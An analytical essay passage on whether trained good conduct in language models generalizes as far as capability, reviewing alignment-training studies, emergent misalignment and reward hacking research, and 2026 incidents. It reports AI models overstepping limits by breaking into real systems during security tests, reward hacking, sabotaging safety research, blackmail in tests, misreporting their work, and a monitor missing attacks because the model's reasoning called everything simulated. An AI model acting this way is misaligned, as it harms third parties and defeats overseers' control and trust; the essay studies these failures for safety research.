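Language models are a harder test of the asymmetry claim than game-playing agents, because their developers deliberately train them to behave well. If a model behaves worse in new situations but keeps its skills, that is good evidence for the claim. But bad behaviour can also come from a factual mistake or a lack of skill, and a model may behave well in a test only because it recognizes the test.

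Two groups at OpenAI tried to instil good behaviour and then measured how far it carried. They got very different results.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including stories in which machines turn on people, and they may learn from it how AIs are expected to behave. Tice and colleagues found some support for this. On multiple-choice questions about tempting situations, their models chose the better action about 60 per cent of the time after training on documents about misbehaving AIs, and about 75 per cent after training on documents about well-behaved ones.

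OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same method in more realistic conditions. The researchers took a model that had finished its general training on text and was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a temptation and acts well, and another on 230,000 in which the AI acts badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training that might mask the effect of the documents.

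The three copies were about equally capable on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming problems. On questions about fictional AIs much like those in the documents, the copy trained on good examples behaved best and the copy trained on bad examples behaved worst, as expected. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were a little less similar to the documents.

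The pattern did not hold in tests even further from training. In seven tests, the model chatted with a user or responded to a described scenario, and the two copies that had read documents differed clearly on only two of them. The copy trained on good examples was less willing to blackmail somebody who was about to replace it, but the copy trained on bad examples did better on hard dilemmas about human well-being. In tests where the model had to act over many steps, such as coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, the average scores of all three copies were indistinguishable.

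This looks like a small example of the asymmetry claim, since the skills were the same everywhere while the lesson about conduct weakened further from training. But the model may have learned a fact about a kind of story rather than a lesson about its own conduct, in which case that fact generalized about as far as one would expect. Someone who reads a hundred novels about honest clerks can likewise say what an honest clerk would do without becoming any more honest. The researchers also suggest they may have used too little text.

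One of their results fits poorly with the asymmetry claim. On every chat test except blackmail, the models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, although this training rewarded only correct solutions to problems. Soares's argument gives no reason to expect that. Better reasoning may have helped the models work out what a decent answer would be or what the test was measuring, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

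### Rewarding good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded the model's own behaviour. They used a language model to write difficult conversations that each called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in one of twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user wants to brighten the lights on 620 warehouse robots, most of them busy, within 50 minutes because an important visitor is coming. A plan scores higher if it avoids updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances.

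These conversations replaced 5 per cent of the usual data in a reinforcement learning run. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing on the usual data alone. The researchers gave both models 53 tests, most of them designed by other people for other purposes, covering deception, cheating on code, scheming, health advice and more. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

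A stricter version of the experiment limited the new training to conversations about health. The resulting model still did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is perfect. It had learned nothing about code from the health conversations, so whatever carried over was more general than a rule about medicine.

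Training on all twelve fields did not reduce capability. The model scored 0.762 on graduate-level science questions, against 0.715 for the comparison model, and 0.305 against 0.234 on a test of realistic software engineering.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several less flattering explanations, including that the new model might simply have learned to refuse. It refused in 23.9 per cent of responses on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the other model, and in 2.7 per cent of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 per cent. But on the questions that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

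The researchers also considered whether the model had become better at noticing tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real conversations, which should make them harder to recognize. The model improved on 14 of those, but by an average of only 3.6 points across the 16, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two sets measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is what one would expect if part of the overall gain came from recognizing tests. The researchers don't rule that out.

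### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in at least four ways:

| | Documents about AIs | Rewards for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Accounts of what other AIs did | The model's own answers, scored against written criteria |
| Settings | AIs facing temptation | Twelve fields of ordinary life and work |
| Timing | Before reinforcement learning | During reinforcement learning |
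| Effect far from the training material | No consistent difference between good and bad examples | Improvement on most tests |

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. Timing could matter a good deal. In the first study, the model was trained on the documents and then went through long reinforcement learning that didn't reward it for continuing to act on them. In the second, training rewarded good conduct and skill at the same time.

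A control experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues shows that the content of the reward matters too. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good conduct improved significantly on seven, so exposure to hard ethical situations was evidently not enough to produce the improvement.

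The difficult conversations serve much the same purpose as the corridor levels with the coin in the alcove. In many of these conversations, pleasing the user and helping the user honestly require different answers, and the honest answer earns more reward. A reward for general helpfulness may have distinguished between these two goals much less often.

So the second study fits Bushnaq's version of the asymmetry claim, in which training corrects goals only when someone sets it up to. It is harder to reconcile with Soares's expectation that such corrections will be shallow, because the effect extended to tasks that looked nothing like the training. But graders could recognize good conduct in all of these conversations, so the study cannot rule out the most worrying proxies, which match the intended goal wherever a grader can check.

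### One bad lesson and many kinds of misconduct

Bad conduct can generalize in the same way. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in areas unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

Jagadeesh and colleagues reproduced it with medicine. They fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice: one that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and one that had received the rewards for good conduct. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

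| Test | Without reinforcement learning | After rewards for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's own goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fall in the first two rows was expected because the fine-tuning trained the models to give bad medical advice. The first model fell about as far on the other three tests, which the fine-tuning did not cover. The second model learned to give bad medical advice nearly as thoroughly, but the damage was mostly limited to medical advice. It isn't clear that the rewards for good conduct caused this difference. Only the second model had been through a long course of reinforcement learning, and that alone might make a model's habits harder to change.

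Several researchers explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and that later training selects one of them to be the assistant. On this account, training on insecure code selects a character that would write such code without being asked, and a malicious or careless assistant that did so would also give bad advice. Wang and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these directions produced misconduct across many tasks. Dupré la Tour found that fine-tuning on bad advice suppressed features associated with a helpful assistant, and that reactivating those features greatly improved the model's behaviour.

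A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 extended the finding to reward hacking, a fault that can arise in ordinary training. A model hacks its reward when it earns the reward by a trick, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models written information about such tricks and then trained them in environments where the tricks worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways. Some tried to sabotage research on AI safety.

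The same researchers tested a remedy that supports the persona account. Instructing a model to misbehave during training makes it misbehave less later, when those instructions are gone. Wichers and colleagues introduced this technique and call it inoculation prompting. The bad behaviour during training is the same with or without the instruction, so the instruction must change what the model learns from it. Cheating against instructions is evidence of a dishonest character, but a request to cheat makes the same behaviour evidence of obedience.

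These results combine two faults that researchers usually keep separate. The reward or the training data was wrong from the start, since it encouraged cheating or contained insecure code. But nobody rewarded harmful advice or sabotage. The model generalized to them from the narrower bad behavior it was trained on, and this second step looks like goal misgeneralization.

### Values tied to one another, and loosely to skill

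The evidence on emergent misalignment suggests that a model's different kinds of good conduct tend to improve or worsen together, but its skills can stay the same when this happens. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't show that a model's values are closely tied to everything else in the network.

The clearest evidence about skills comes from Anthropic. Its researchers had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. They gave it and eight ordinary Claude models a simulated security exercise that could be completed only by attacking an outside company. They made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than ability. The variant attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the ordinary models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, ever did. The 38 per cent figure has a wide margin of error because it comes from one model and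 one simplified scenario, but the difference is hard to attribute to skill.

That is the orthogonality thesis on a small scale. Training on different rewards changed what the model was willing to do but left it competent. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that conduct can also improve without any loss of capability.

The values of a language model are connected, but only weakly. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107. The correlation would be much higher if each model simply had a better or worse character overall, because a model that did well on one test would then do well on nearly all of them. A single factor accounted for only 28.2 per cent of the variation, though this is more than the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance.

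A model's character also affects how easily a user can redirect it. When the researchers added an instruction to play a careless medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model rewarded for good conduct fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved by almost the same amount when told to be careful. So a new prompt can replace a model's task, but training can make some replacements harder than others. This resistance is useful when the trained values are right, but it would entrench wrong values just as effectively.

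The persona account weakens the argument for AI risk in one way and strengthens it in another. It adds to the case against treating a trained goal as a random draw, because many of the characters in human writing are decent. But it also means that a fault in one part of training, such as a badly written coding test, can change a model's behaviour in situations nobody thought to check.

### Models that entered real systems

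In 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on July 30. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and published a much fuller assessment of the first three.

All four cases began with an exercise in which the model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

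Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. Over a long run, it published malicious software in a public repository, other people's computers installed it, and the model used what it obtained to get into a real company's database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it acts, it repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation. An internal research model of roughly equal ability spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into outside accounts. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name.

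The models clearly remained capable. They worked for between 10 and 34 hours, dealt with unexpected obstacles and reached systems that nobody had prepared for them. It is less clear whether anything went wrong with their goals and, if so, what.

### Mistaken belief

Anthropic's first explanation was that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. If so, the incidents were closer to a capability failure. In terms of the ideal planner described earlier, the models' estimates of what would happen were wrong, but their values might have been good.

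Some evidence still supports this. The internal model stopped when it discovered the truth, and Mythos 5 also stopped when researchers reran its attempt with unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise and found no run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm after stating that both the systems and the people in them were real.

But a model that is merely confused about whether its surroundings are real should act differently as the evidence changes. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued what it was doing. At several points in the original run, it had responded to signs that its surroundings were real by noting that its next step would work whether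 or not they were.

Mythos 5's mistakes are also suspicious because they consistently favoured finishing the task. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the record, the copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. The test's instructions may explain part of this gap, since the original model had them in front of it and had some reason to trust them. But the original model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and now regrets making strong claims in July about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

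The configuration error cannot have been the only cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions there too.

### Reckless pursuit of the task

Anthropic's second finding is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. This tendency explains why somewhat better evidence made so little difference to Mythos 5, and why certainty did make a difference.

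Suppose a model assigns a value of 1 to finishing the task and −*c* to harming real people. If it assigns probability *p* to its surroundings being real, it will carry on as long as *p* × *c* is less than 1. A model with a *c* of 20 stops once *p* passes 5 per cent, while one with a *c* of 1.05 carries on until *p* passes about 95 per cent. Both would stop if they were certain their surroundings were real, so testing them only in that case doesn't distinguish the careful model from the reckless one. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 does this calculation, but its behaviour resembles that of the second model.

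Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. The model seems to have given weight to authorization but failed to check whether it had any.

The incidents were serious but narrow. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise, concealed what it had done or worked with other AIs. In some runs, the models tried to stop the task. The argument for catastrophe requires an AI with ambitious goals of its own, and these models had, at most, the goal of finishing their assigned task.

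### A misgeneralized goal

One possible explanation for this recklessness is that training taught Mythos 5 to complete tasks, when the intended goal was to complete them within certain limits. If tasks in training nearly always have a permitted solution, the two goals lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour in an exercise with no permitted solution and an open route to the internet, much as heading for the coin and heading for the wall do in CoinRun when the coin is moved away from the wall.

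Anthropic's search of its training records gives this explanation some support. About 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes contained mild biased reasoning, in which the model recognized a rule and argued its way around it. In 42 per cent of those episodes, it reasoned that the tests would not check. About one episode in 4,000 contained reasoning close to that in the incident, with the model excusing bad behaviour because its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of faulty tasks whose intended solutions were unavailable.

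Other findings fit less well. If training had steadily rewarded biased reasoning, the share of episodes containing it should have grown, but for Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4 per cent early in training to 2.0 per cent near the end. Anthropic found no definite root cause. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models overstep boundaries more than others. If so, the original fault would be a bad reward, as in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study.

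Mythos 5's behaviour fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization fairly well. The model could respect the limits of an exercise, since it did so when the evidence left no doubt, and its behaviour was consistent with the goal of getting the secret by any available means. But the definition would also cover a model with the right goal and a habit of believing whatever is convenient. From outside, it would be hard to tell such a model from one with the wrong goal, and it would do much the same damage if it always convinced itself that the limits didn't apply.

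Biased reasoning also weakened one tool people might use to correct a bad goal. Anthropic tested whether a monitoring system that uses another Claude model to read transcripts would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

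### Consistent failures and erratic ones

A system with a stable wrong goal should fail consistently in the same direction, whereas a confused system should fail in different ways. This difference matters for the case for AI risk because an erratic AI may cause accidents but is unlikely to carry out a long plan against human interests.

The incidents include both consistent and inconsistent behaviour. Mythos 5 acted fairly consistently, and kept attacking when researchers reran the episode and changed the evidence. But when they questioned it afterwards, it gave inconsistent answers about possible harm, which small changes in the question influenced. The internal model stopped its attack in the original run, but continued on most occasions when researchers restarted it from earlier points. Its good behaviour was therefore unreliable, and a single transcript would have given a much too favourable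 picture of it.

Anthropic also tested eight models on simulated exercises like those in the incidents. In one test, an automated examiner set up a security exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the other, the models had coding tasks that they could not complete without probing the boundary of the isolated system they were working in. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model did something severely harmful or tried to cross the boundary:

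| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Newer models don't do steadily worse, as they should if alignment simply fell behind as capability grew. Within the Opus series, attempts to cross the boundary became less common with every release, while severely harmful actions followed no clear trend. Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests. In a separate test of biased reasoning, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did best, and most of the older models did worse than Mythos 5.

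Opus 5 improved on that test during its reinforcement learning, although Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning at the time. Adding more alignment training environments also reduced biased reasoning. As in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, training for good conduct affected a fault that nobody had targeted.

The newer models' scores need some caution because all the exercises were simulations, and these models did severe harm only after correctly saying so. The examiner was also trying to provoke misconduct, which probably makes the rates higher than in ordinary use. For Mythos 5, the average over 150 runs is informative mainly because it is so far from the others, and a failure that occurs in 82 per cent of runs is more than occasional.

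### A more capable model that behaved worse

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model also tended to go beyond a request without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

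Shortly before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it also strengthened its alignment training and the thresholds a model has to meet. Stricter thresholds could explain why it cancelled a release it might once have allowed, but not why the new model did worse than the old one on the same evaluations.

The decision is therefore good evidence that alignment does not necessarily keep pace with capability, even at a company trying to improve both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described this possibility in August, when the company paused other work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

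GPT-6.1 Astra's worse results are not evidence that greater capability reduces alignment, since alignment at least partly improved between the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's evaluations found GPT-6 Astra more likely to respect safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The published results also don't show why GPT-6.1 Astra did worse. A reward that favoured finished tasks over honest reports would produce the same pattern as a goal that misgeneralized from correct rewards.

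The two companies also differed in whether they caught such faults in time. OpenAI found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached the public. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave as badly as it did, because nobody had tested it on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real.
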